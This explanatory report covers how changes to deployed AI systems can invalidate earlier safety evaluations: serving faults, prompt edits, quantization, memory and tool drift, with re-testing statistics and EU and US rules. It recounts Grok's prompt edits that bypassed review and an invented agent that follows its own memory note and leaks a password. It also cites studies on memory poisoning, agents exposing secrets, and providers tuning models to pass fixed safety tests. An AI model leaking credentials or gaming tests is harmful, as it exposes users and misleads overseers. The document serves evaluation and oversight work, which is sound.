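Software around the model controls what the model can see, and a fault in that software can resemble a fault in the model. Claude Code normally keeps a record of Claude's reasoning so that Claude can see why it edited a file or used a tool. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it on every later turn. Claude continued its task but lost track of its reasons, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

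The change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made the problem hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

The invented company's safety test would not have caught such a bug either if each of its 1,000 requests started a new conversation, because none of those conversations would have been idle for an hour. Yet a lost record could affect safety. If the assistant had reasoned that a command would delete a user's files, that reasoning might no longer be available to it a few turns later.

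### Computation at inference

A provider can give a model more time to reason, or let it produce several answers and choose one, without changing its weights. The preview of OpenAI's o3, for example, solved more of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when given more computing power. So a model that shows no dangerous ability when tested with little computing power may still show it when given more.

A small change can have a larger effect than tests show. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort in March 2026 after internal tests showed only slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users soon reported that the product felt less intelligent. Anthropic restored the old default, then set a higher one for Claude Opus 4.7.

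The effect on refusals is harder to predict. A model that reasons for longer might notice that a request is dangerous, or it might find a way to justify an answer. The effect of producing more answers is simpler to calculate. If each answer has an independent chance p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer among k is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At the limit of 0.3 percent, the chance that at least one of 100 answers is harmful is 26 percent. Suppose the invented company adds a feature that writes 100 drafts and shows the user the one ranked most helpful. If the ranking program scores harmful detail as helpful, the user could see harmful answers far more often than 0.3 percent of the time.

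### Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse while the model's weights stayed the same. Anthropic later published an unusually detailed account:

| Fault | What went wrong | Models and extent | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some ordinary requests went to servers configured for very long texts | Sonnet 4: 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | From 5 August; Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and completed it on all platforms by 18 September |
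| Corrupted output | A faulty setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; share not given | 25–28 August for the Opus models, 25 August–2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler | The software sometimes dropped the most likely token | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4; share not given | From late August; Anthropic reversed the change on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

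The routing fault became much worse on 29 August, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across servers. About 30 percent of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some had many more misrouted, because later messages in a conversation usually went to the same server as the first. On Amazon's cloud service, however, never more than 0.18 percent of requests were misrouted. On Google's, the share stayed below 0.0004 percent, so a tester using that service would have had almost no chance of seeing the fault.

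The second fault put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious errors into computer code. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes a notice in which Anthropic said the disruption to Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours and traced it to an update of its serving software.

The compiler fault began with an earlier repair. Claude's token probabilities are 16-bit numbers, but the compiler for Google's TPU chips converted some calculations to 32 bits to save time. Different parts of the program could then calculate different results for which token was most likely, and that token sometimes disappeared. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround.

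The workaround had been hiding another fault, in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. For some batch sizes and model configurations, this method returned completely wrong results. The fault could appear or disappear depending on which calculations ran before or after the method and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which was slightly slower.

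#### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations on a change, has engineers try it out, and releases it to a small group first. It gives several reasons why these checks were not enough to catch the three faults. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so one bad token may not spoil an answer. The evaluations were also noisy, and privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

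By a rough calculation, a benchmark could have detected little of the misrouting in early August. Suppose a healthy model answers 80 percent of 1,000 questions correctly. Chance alone typically moves such a score by about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8 percent of the questions go to the wrong servers and every one of those answers is wrong, the score falls by only about 0.6 points. Most misrouted answers were presumably not wrong, so the actual drop would have been even smaller.

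Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve users. It reported lower quality but didn't mention any increase in harmful answers. Still, the compiler fault could remove the most likely token, which may be the first word of a refusal.

### Later changes and incidents

OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on 6 August 2026 but kept the previous version in Codex, its programming assistant, and in ChatGPT Work. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, calls these the July and August versions. If a result for "GPT-5.6 Sol" doesn't specify the version, the reader has to find out which product the testers used.

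Unplanned faults have also continued. *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026), a page from the outage-tracking company IsDown, reports that another OpenAI model intermittently gave incomplete or malformed answers for about 10.5 hours on 14 August. On 27 October OpenAI opened an investigation into three of its programming interfaces, titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), and its first notice gave no cause. Neither notice described a change in safety, but a customer who evaluated one of these models during the fault might have recorded results that didn't apply the next day.

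### When the system stays the same

An old result can lose its force even if every hash still matches. One cause is a change in what people ask. If requests of type k make up a share wₖ of the total and have a harmful-answer rate of pₖ, the overall rate is

p = Σ wₖpₖ

Suppose the assistant gives harmful answers to 5 percent of dangerous requests in one language and to none in any other. If ten of the 1,000 test requests are in that language, the test has a 60 percent chance of finding no harmful answers, and the overall rate of harmful answers is 0.05 percent. The company then starts selling the assistant in a country where people speak the language, and the language's share of dangerous requests rises to 20 percent. The overall rate is now 1 percent, more than three times the limit that the test seemed to establish.

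Growth can have a similar effect if what matters is the number of harmful answers. At a constant rate of 0.3 percent, a service that grows from 10,000 such requests a day to a million goes from 30 harmful answers a day to 3,000.

Attackers change the requests on purpose, and the limit of 0.3 percent doesn't cover a trick that was missing from the 1,000 test requests. They can also try repeatedly. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is calculated the same way as for the feature with 100 drafts.

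Better *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show what it can do, mostly affects tests of dangerous abilities. If experts can't get a model to plan a laboratory experiment, they have shown only that their instructions and tools were not enough. Another team may succeed with the same weights a year later. The set-up also matters. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer biology questions well once they had a summary to read. A report that a model lacks an ability should therefore state when the testers tried to elicit it and how hard they tried.

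The table lists the results that each kind of change puts in doubt.

| Change | Results in doubt | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless fine-tuning | Refusals on any subject | Strong that it can do harm; results range from a clear improvement on one benchmark to a loss of more than 80 percentage points |
| Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples | Behaviour on unrelated subjects | Strong in controlled experiments; varies widely by model |
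| Ordinary quantization | Scores for ability, and perhaps refusals that were already close | Limited; one small comparison found little change in toxic answers |
| Quantization of a model from a dishonest developer | Every result from the full-precision version | Strong in experiments |
| Edited system prompt | Quality, tone and refusals | Strong; public incidents at Anthropic and xAI |
| New tools or agent software | Long tasks, and anything that depends on stored or retrieved text | Moderate; the best-documented incident concerned quality |
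| More computation at inference | Claims that the model lacks a dangerous ability | Strong for ability; unclear for refusals |
| New serving software, hardware or routing | Any result, for the requests affected | Strong for quality; no reported effect on safety in Anthropic's case |
| New users, attacks or elicitation methods, same system | Failure rates, and claims that the model lacks an ability | Strong in principle; the size depends on the case |

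## Deciding what to re-test after a change

Repeating every test after every change would be the safest policy, but few companies that edit their prompts and software every week could afford it. Engineers in other industries rely on *change control*, a fixed procedure for proposing, assessing, testing, approving, recording and reversing changes. The invented company's version could have eight steps:

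1. Request. An engineer describes the change, the reason for it and the expected effect.
2. Comparison of manifests. A program lists every hash that differs between the proposed configuration and the last one the company evaluated. If the engineer asked for a new prompt but the hash of the serving software also differs, the request goes back.
3. Analysis of claims. The company goes through the statements it has based on earlier tests and marks those the change could affect.
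4. Choice of tests. For each marked claim, an employee chooses a test and writes down which result would block the release.
5. Approval. Someone other than the author of the change reads the results and decides.
6. Staged release. A small share of users gets the new version first.
7. Comparison. The company runs both versions side by side and compares them.
8. Completion or rollback. The company extends the new version to everyone or restores the old one.

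The second step compares against the last *evaluated* configuration because small changes add up. If ten daily edits each raise the rate of harmful answers by 0.05 percentage points, no comparison with the previous day's version will look alarming, but the total rise is 0.5 points.

Software can enforce the approval step. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a release gate for AI agents that deploy software, which would work equally well for human engineers. A testing system, a code-review system and a security scanner each sign a separate statement. The gate opens only if the tests passed and covered at least 80 percent of the code, at least two reviewers approved, no review comment is unresolved, and the scanner found no serious flaw. Each statement identifies one release and expires after a short time, so nobody can reuse an approval for a later change. The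 invented company could use the top hash of the new manifest to identify the release. The gate is only a proof of concept, and a reviewer who approves without reading would still let a bad change through.

### Four changes to the invented assistant

The company has made three claims so far: the assistant gave no harmful answers to 1,000 test requests, the classifier alone blocked 980 of 1,000 dangerous texts, and the training data contained no instructions for growing pathogens. Suppose it also found that the assistant wrongly declined 20 of 1,000 ordinary requests. Its engineers now propose four changes.

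| Change | What differs in the manifest | Results that still hold | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the weights at 4 bits | Weights, and often the serving software | Training data; classifier on the saved texts, if its software is unchanged | Both sets of requests, and the model's abilities |
| Add a line to the system prompt | System prompt | Training data; classifier on the saved texts | Both sets of requests, with the complete new prompt |
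| Raise the classifier's threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 | Classifier | Training data; the model's draft answers | Saved scores, and the drafts that the classifier would now allow |
| Move from build 4127 of the serving software to build 4131 | Serving software | Training data | Token probabilities, speed under load, and a sample of both sets |

Quantization needs the most testing because it alters the calculation behind every answer. The company should also run the dangerous requests with the classifier off, since the classifier could hide that the model now refuses fewer of them.

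Rolling back this change also takes some planning, because the 16-bit weights need four times as much memory as the 4-bit ones. If the company gives up the extra chips on release day, it can't restore the old version when complaints arrive a week later.

The new line in the prompt tells the assistant to keep its answers under 100 words. Restoring the old prompt takes seconds, but the new line could affect any answer, so the engineers need to repeat both sets of requests. They should use the exact prompt that users will get, since a similar line in Anthropic's prompt for Claude Code caused trouble when combined with other changes.

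The threshold change needs hardly any new computation if the company saved its draft answers and their scores. If 941 of the 1,000 dangerous texts scored at least 0.90, the classifier would now block 94.1 percent of them instead of 98 percent. Suppose also that 14 drafts in the test of the whole assistant scored between 0.80 and 0.90. The new setting lets through these drafts, which the old one blocked, so an employee has to read only those 14. If three are harmful, the assistant's measured rate of harmful answers rises from zero to 0.3 percent, and its upper limit at 95 percent confidence rises from 0.3 to about 0.8 percent.

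Lowering the threshold to 0.70 would make the classifier block more answers. If the classifier can only block answers, this change can't let through harmful ones that were blocked before, so the company only has to check how many more ordinary requests the assistant declines.

A change to the serving software doesn't alter the weights, so the old and new builds should give nearly the same probabilities for the same text. The company can feed saved answers through both and compare the probabilities token by token. It should do this for every batch size and type of chip it uses, because the compiler fault at Anthropic in 2025 appeared only under some conditions. If the differences are no larger than rounding can explain, re-running a few hundred of the old requests may be enough as a further check. The company also has to time the classifier at busy hours, since a slower build could delay its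 scores.

### How many requests a comparison needs

Suppose the old version gives harmful answers to 1 percent of a difficult set of requests, and the company wants to know whether the new version's rate has risen to 2 percent. If it sends n independent requests to each version, the standard error of the difference between the two measured rates is

SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the test to detect the change 80 percent of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 2.80 × SE and solving for n gives

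n = 2.80² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

requests for each version. A jump from 1 to 5 percent would take only about 280, while a rise from 1 to 1.5 percent would take about 7,700.

With 1,000 requests per version, the company would miss a doubling in the rate of harmful answers from 1 to 2 percent more often than not. If the old version gave 10 harmful answers and the new one gave 20, the p-value would be about 0.07, and an engineer might report "no significant difference". But the 95 percent confidence interval for the change would run from a fall of 0.1 percentage points to a rise of 2.1, so the rate may not have changed or it may have tripled.

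To claim that the new version is about as safe as the old one, the company has to decide the largest rise in the rate of unsafe responses it would accept, then release the new version only if the results rule out anything larger. If both versions really have a rate of 1 percent, ruling out a rise of one percentage point takes about 1,200 requests per version, and ruling out half a point takes about 4,900. These figures allow a 5 percent chance of passing a version whose rise is exactly at the limit, and a 20 percent chance of failing one whose rate hasn't changed.

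A company can re-test with fewer requests by sending the same ones to both versions and looking only at those on which the versions differ. Suppose the new version repeats all the old failures and adds new ones on 1 percent of the requests. If the two versions were equally reliable, six differences would all go the same way by chance only once in 32 times. About 800 requests would give an 80 percent chance of finding at least six new failures. The reduction in requests mostly disappears if failures are so random that even the old version fails on different requests each time.

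### What a staged release can catch

In a staged release, the company might give 1 percent of users the new version for a few days. It should assign versions by user instead of by request, so that no conversation switches versions halfway through. It should also save the manifest's top hash with every answer. Comparing the versions over the same hours prevents the effects of a busy weekend from being mistaken for effects of the update.

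This will quickly reveal crashes, slow replies and a surge in refusals, but rare harm takes much longer to detect. Suppose 0.01 percent of everyday answers are harmful and the update doubles that rate. By the formula above, the company would need to grade about 235,000 answers from each version. With 100,000 requests a day and 1 percent of them going to the new version, collecting that version's answers would take 235 days. A first week without visible problems therefore can't replace the tests before release, which use requests much more likely to produce harmful answers.

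Before the release starts, the company should write down which results would trigger a rollback, because people who have worked on an update for months tend to find reasons to wait. It should also practise the rollback, since restoring GPT-4o took OpenAI about a day. After a rollback, comparing hashes with the old manifest will show whether every component has returned to its earlier state.

### How changes to Grok got past review

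The first of the three incidents with Grok's system prompt came in February 2025. Users found an instruction in the prompt to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, and the company removed it.

On 14 May, someone altered the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said that the change was unauthorized and had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

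Grok's antisemitic posts followed in July. This time xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the bot and added outdated instructions, including one to match the tone of the post it was answering. The company removed that code, restructured the system and said it would publish the new prompt.

Publishing the prompts in May hadn't prevented this, because a published file doesn't show what other code adds to it. A company should therefore hash and review the complete text that reaches the model. A written rule that every edit needs review is also weak if one employee still has the password to skip it. The invented company could build its serving software to reject any prompt that lacks a second person's signature. With the same check, Grok would have kept its old prompt in February and May unless a colleague had approved the changes.

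### Urgent security fixes

Suppose a flaw in the assistant's code runner lets malicious web pages read users' files, and attackers are using it against 40 people a day. The full tests take three days, so waiting would expose another 120 people. The engineers estimate that a hurried fix has a 5 percent chance of breaking something else and harming 500 people before they can reverse it, or 25 on average. In general, releasing early does less harm if

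p × L < r × d

where p is the chance that the fix is faulty, L is the number of people a faulty fix would harm, r is the number the flaw harms each day, and d is the delay in days. If attackers reached only one person a month, waiting would be the better choice.

The engineers may be too optimistic about p. At Anthropic, fixing one compiler bug exposed another that the old workaround had been hiding. Switching off the code runner might be a safer first step, since it would stop the attacks at once and users would lose only one feature for a few days. The company should still run a short test, because the model may respond badly without a tool it usually has.

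If the company can't switch the tool off, it can use a shorter version of the normal procedure. A second engineer approves the fix, and the team runs about a hundred of the most informative requests before release. Until the complete tests finish, the manifest lists the new configuration as not fully evaluated, and the company doesn't quote the old results for it. The company also needs a plan other than rollback in case the fix goes wrong, because restoring the old version would reopen the flaw.

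### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, *high-risk* systems include those used in hiring, education or critical infrastructure. Providers must put these systems through a *conformity assessment*, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, and repeat it after a *substantial modification*. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that a change counts as substantial only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

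Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial if the provider defined and documented them in the first assessment. The Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance, so a major update to the serving software could require a new assessment even if the model stays the same.

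Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, whose members include Apple and Microsoft. The paper describes several borderline cases for a program that ranks job applicants. The employer might retrain it on the latest year's applications, lower the cut-off for the shortlist, or get a version with a new underlying model from the vendor. Whether any of these changes is substantial depends partly on how broadly the vendor described the system in its first assessment, so vendors have a reason to foresee as many changes as they can.

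Under the EU's general guidance on product rules, a manufacturer reassessing a changed product need not repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect. The guidance also treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. A criterion in draft guidance on a related law, the Cyber Resilience Act, is whether an update creates risks that the first assessment didn't anticipate, such as new ways to attack the product. By that criterion, a narrow security fix would usually count as routine.

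The hardest of Schnurr's examples involves several systems in a hospital. One program estimates each patient's risk from surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward and uses this estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The maker of the first program recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance. This recalibration probably isn't a substantial modification, but the risk scores now mean something slightly different, and the alarm program may work less well even though nobody has changed it. A hospital that used the eight steps would see that one hash had changed, but it would still have to trace everything that depends on the scores.

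Most of this is not yet in force for high-risk systems. EU lawmakers have postponed the duties to late 2027 or 2028, and in June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus, also changed Article 43, but the Commission's website still showed the old wording. A general assistant such as the invented company's isn't automatically high-risk, but a customer who turned it into a tool for ranking job applicants would become the provider of a high-risk system.

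### The one-third compute threshold

Another EU rule covers companies that modify someone else's *general-purpose* model, one that can do many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

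The invented company, which fine-tuned another developer's model, is nowhere near that line. Suppose the base model trained on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight per token, which gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

operations. Fine-tuning on 50,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each takes about 2.1 × 10¹⁹, or one 300,000th as much. The company would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach a third. Guo and colleagues badly weakened models' refusals with only 100 harmless examples, so the threshold is of little use for deciding what to re-test.

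The Commission designed the threshold to decide who has to document a model, rather than what to re-test, and acknowledges that few modifications currently reach it. Abraham and Bucknall describe it as a threshold for substantial modification under Article 25 of the Act, but that article deals with high-risk systems, and the guidelines use the term "significant change" instead.

The threshold does not apply to the original provider. The Commission counts everything the provider does to a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model's life, so the flattering April 2025 version of GPT-4o was the same model as the previous version. The provider still has to keep its documentation up to date, and for the most advanced models it has to assess risks continuously. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to the Commission's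 *General FAQ*, full enforcement for general-purpose models, including fines, began on 2 August 2026.

### Other rules on modified products

Providers of general-purpose AI can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. California's SB 53 is a law on the most advanced models. The other rules in the table come from industries with a longer history of certifying products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, and UN Regulation 156 covers software in vehicles.

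| Rule | What triggers it | What the company then has to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (2025) | Good reason to think that the argument for the model's safety no longer holds, for example after more training, new tools or more computation at inference | Update the model report, before release if the company made the change deliberately |
| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one | Publish a transparency report by the time of release |
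| FDA change control plan | A significant change outside the plan the FDA authorized | Apply to the FDA again |
| Common Criteria assurance continuity | A change with a major effect on security | Have the product evaluated again |
| UN Regulation 156 | An update that affects a vehicle's legal approval | Ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one |

Under SB 53, the developer has to explain in its published safety framework how it determines that a modification is substantial enough to report. A developer that sets a high threshold could therefore change a model considerably without publishing anything. The EU code also leaves the initial judgement to the developer, but it requires an updated report at least every six months for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions.

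Under Common Criteria, the developer writes an analysis of each change and its effects, and the body that issued the certificate decides whether the change is minor. If it is, the body adds the new version to the certificate without a new evaluation.

The FDA approves some changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* that describes each planned change, the tests it must pass, and its likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan. The invented company could write a similar plan for its classifier. The plan might let engineers move the threshold between 0.75 and 0.85 if the classifier still blocks at least 97 percent of the saved dangerous texts and the assistant declines no more than 3 percent of ordinary requests. Fine-tuning is harder to approve in advance because its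 side effects are difficult to predict.

UN Regulation 156 requires car makers to have a certified system for managing software updates and to assess whether each update affects the vehicle's approval. Car makers give approval-related software an identification number that inspectors can read from the vehicle. If an update fails, the vehicle must restore the previous software version or enter a safe state.

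### What developers say triggers a new evaluation

Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers document substantial re-evaluation for major releases. Deciding what to re-test is harder for smaller changes between releases, and the developers' safety frameworks leave much of that decision to judgement.

The first frameworks had numerical triggers. OpenAI's 2023 draft called for new evaluations whenever *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, had more than doubled. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for them after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's 2024 policy used a fourfold increase or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, but the company rewrote that policy in February 2026.

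OpenAI's 2025 framework relies more on description. It covers new models that advance the frontier of ability and smaller updates that are unexpectedly capable. It also covers major changes in how OpenAI offers a model, such as releasing the weights, if they make an earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards out of date. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI separately promised to consider problems such as deception and unreliability before each launch, and to block a launch over expert testers' concerns even if the scores looked good.

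Most of these triggers are based on an increase in dangerous capability. None of the invented company's four changes is likely to make the model much more capable, but two or three could make it less safe. A framework that covers only capability would miss a classifier that now lets through 59 of 1,000 dangerous texts instead of 20.

The frameworks' wording also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer has kept its promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, and seven give internal auditors no role. Some developers had weakened their commitments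 without clear justification. The scores measure what the documents promise, so a developer may do better or worse in practice.

### Capability, drift and component triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own consequence.

- A *capability trigger* applies if a change shifts benchmark scores beyond a set limit, significantly alters refusals on a fixed set of safety requests, or gives the model a dangerous ability it didn't have before. The provider then has to carry out a full re-evaluation.
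- A *drift trigger* applies if the answers to a large set of prompts move further than a calibrated limit, even under the same model name. The provider has to update its documentation.
- A *component trigger* applies if the provider changes a part such as the system prompt, a classifier, the routing or the tools. The provider has to disclose the change within a fixed time, whatever its effect.

The invented company's new prompt line and classifier threshold would both set off the component trigger immediately. If the higher threshold let through enough harmful answers, it would also set off the capability trigger. Abraham and Bucknall's examples of components don't include serving software or numerical precision, but they should. On a narrow reading of the current list, the company could install the new build or the 4-bit weights without telling anyone, unless the answers changed measurably.

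The component trigger is the easiest to apply because it only requires comparing two manifests. The other two need numerical limits, and those in the proposal are only illustrations. Someone still has to decide which behaviours matter and how much change in them is acceptable. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist fixed limits, which would add to their costs and reduce their freedom to make quick changes.

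They also raise the objection to their own proposal that providers may optimize for the tests. Suppose a regulator fixes a set of 500 safety requests, and a provider's engineers adjust each new version until its refusals on those 500 match the old ones. The trigger never goes off, even if the model has become much more willing to help with dangerous requests outside the set. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because engineers keep the versions that pass.

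Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly, or letting qualified outsiders use prompts that the provider never sees. They expect this to reduce the problem but not remove it. Each time a provider learns that a version has failed a secret test and tries again, it learns a little about the test. Changing the requests also means that scores from different sets aren't directly comparable, but the tester can run each new set on the old version too, if that version is still available. The invented company could also hide a few hundred test requests from the engineers who write its prompts, and replace those requests after several uses.

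## Systems whose memory and tools change in use

The eight steps of change control begin when an engineer proposes a change, but an agent's behavior can change without a proposal. The agent saves notes as it works and calls software that other people maintain, so the model's input can change every day while its weights stay the same.

The following can all change without a release:

- Memories. Many agents save notes, summaries or whole conversations and later put the relevant ones in front of the model.
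- Retrieved documents. Customers add files to a collection, and web pages change.
- Skills. These are packages of instructions or code for one kind of task. Users can install them, and some agents write their own.
- Remote tools. The company behind a tool can change its code, or the description from which the model learns when and how to use it.
- Permissions. An administrator may give the agent a new password or access to another mailbox.
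- Files and scheduled jobs. An agent on someone's own computer can edit settings files or arrange for a program to run every night.
- Lessons from experience. Some agents write down what worked in earlier tasks and use it as a strategy in later ones.

*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes most of these for OpenClaw, a free AI agent that people run on their own machines. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent's identity consists of its prompt, tools, credentials and current state, all of which can change while the model stays the same.

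### A note that changes the agent's behaviour

Suppose the invented company gives its assistant a memory. The company adds the program that saves and retrieves notes to the manifest. It can't list the notes themselves, because they come from customers' conversations after release. The company repeats its 1,000 test requests, each with an empty memory, and again gets no harmful answers.

One customer is an online shop. In March, an employee asks the assistant why the checkout page is slow. The assistant prints a settings file from the shop's shared folder, which contains the shop's database password. It finds the fault and saves a note: "To check the shop, print the settings file and include it in the report." In May, a colleague asks for another check and a report for an outside contractor. The assistant retrieves the note and follows it, so the contractor receives the password.

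Every hash in the manifest still matches, and so does the hardware's signed report, which covers only what the server loaded at startup. To find the cause, an engineer copies the shop's memory and sends the colleague's request 50 times with the note and 50 times without it. The password appears in 46 of the reports written with the note and in none of the others.

Nobody attacked the system, and the note was harmless in March, when its only reader already had access to the password. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which an agent exposes passwords by following its own old note about a routine check.

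### Measuring the effect of memory

A rising number of failures doesn't prove that memory is the cause. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent with memory on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its failures accumulated over time, but so did those of an agent without memory, because the emails became more frequent and more sensitive as the company approached bankruptcy.

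The researchers therefore kept the test requests fixed and varied only the memory:

1. Empty the memory and replay the first 200 interactions to fill it.
2. Send 40 fixed, harmless requests, without letting the agent save anything from them.
3. Send the same requests to the same model with no memory.
4. Count a failure as memory-induced only if the answer with memory is unsafe, the answer without it is safe, and the unsafe content matches something the agent retrieved.
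5. Repeat with 400 interactions, then 600, and so on.

Eight memory designs were tested in a simulated medical practice and a simulated university office, with about 4,000 interactions in each setting. Designs that searched widely through old material reached failure rates of roughly 30 to 50 percent, while one that favoured recent material often stayed between 10 and 20 percent. Shuffling the interactions left most of the increase in failures in place, so the increase came mainly from what the memory contained rather than the order of events.

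These rates don't predict how often an ordinary user would see a failure, because the researchers picked requests that had made at least one design fail in a trial run. With randomly chosen requests, the rates were lower but still rose as the memory grew.

They also tested two agents that work directly on a user's computer, OpenClaw and SecLaw, with four language models. They planted unique strings as passwords, gave each agent 20 programming tasks, and added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, routine notes. Failures became more common in all seven combinations of model and agent tested, and no agent flagged the unsafe step. GPT-5.4 exposed passwords at a rate of 10 percent in OpenClaw and 30 percent in SecLaw. With 20 tasks, the difference is about four tasks, which is only weak evidence that OpenClaw is safer.

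Behaviour can also change within a single long session. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate for harmful requests rose from about 5 to about 40 percent as the context grew longer, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 to about 10 percent at 200,000 tokens. Both are older models, but the opposite results show that a tester can't assume long sessions shift every model's refusal rate in the same direction.

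The change can also be sudden. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) measured agents' safety before and after they accumulated experience. In one test, safety stayed stable until round 60 and then collapsed, so a tester who stopped at round 50 would have reported no problem. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that safety fell substantially when misleading material or biased feedback entered the memory, and that static warnings in the prompt were not enough to prevent this.

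### How often remote tools change

Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an *MCP server*, and a public registry lists these servers by name.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1 percent had changed their description, software packages or web address. In 40.6 percent, the identifiers stayed the same while the description or the destination changed. The study found 370 servers that had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also keeps no record of tool definitions, so the study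 couldn't count changes in what the tools do.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found less change. About 11.9 percent of server records changed within 30 days, but only 3.3 percent of the short descriptions did. Three quarters of the servers never changed. The two studies' results are closer than they look, because Kraishan's 51.1 percent excludes servers with a single version. The servers that changed in Kraishan's study make up 21 percent of the whole registry.

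Changing an agent's tools can make it perform worse. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit the tools of 123 servers, based on the kinds of changes found in real version histories, then gave 12 models 201 tasks. Performance fell by 13.7 percent for GPT-5.4 and 14.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding and modifying tools caused the decline, while removing unneeded ones made almost no difference. The edits were simulated, and the study measured task success, not whether the agents also became less safe.

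### Fixing tool versions and checking responses

The invented company can record each tool's exact version and a hash of its description, and have its software refuse the tool if either changes. Computing the hashes takes very little computation, but an employee has to review every change, and customers may go without the tool or a security fix during the review. At the rate Bharti measured for registry descriptions, a company with 20 typical tools would have about 15 changes a year to review.

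Bharti found that re-checking just the 5 percent of servers that change most would catch only about a fifth of the description changes among servers already in the registry. Most of the servers that changed their description had never done so before. Bharti recommends re-checking a server whenever its hash changes and occasionally reviewing the whole list.

A tool's behaviour can change while its version number stays the same. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, sent the same requests to 59 tools from 16 published servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to respond differently although their version numbers had not changed. One likely reason is that the online service a tool calls can change while the package on the user's computer does not.

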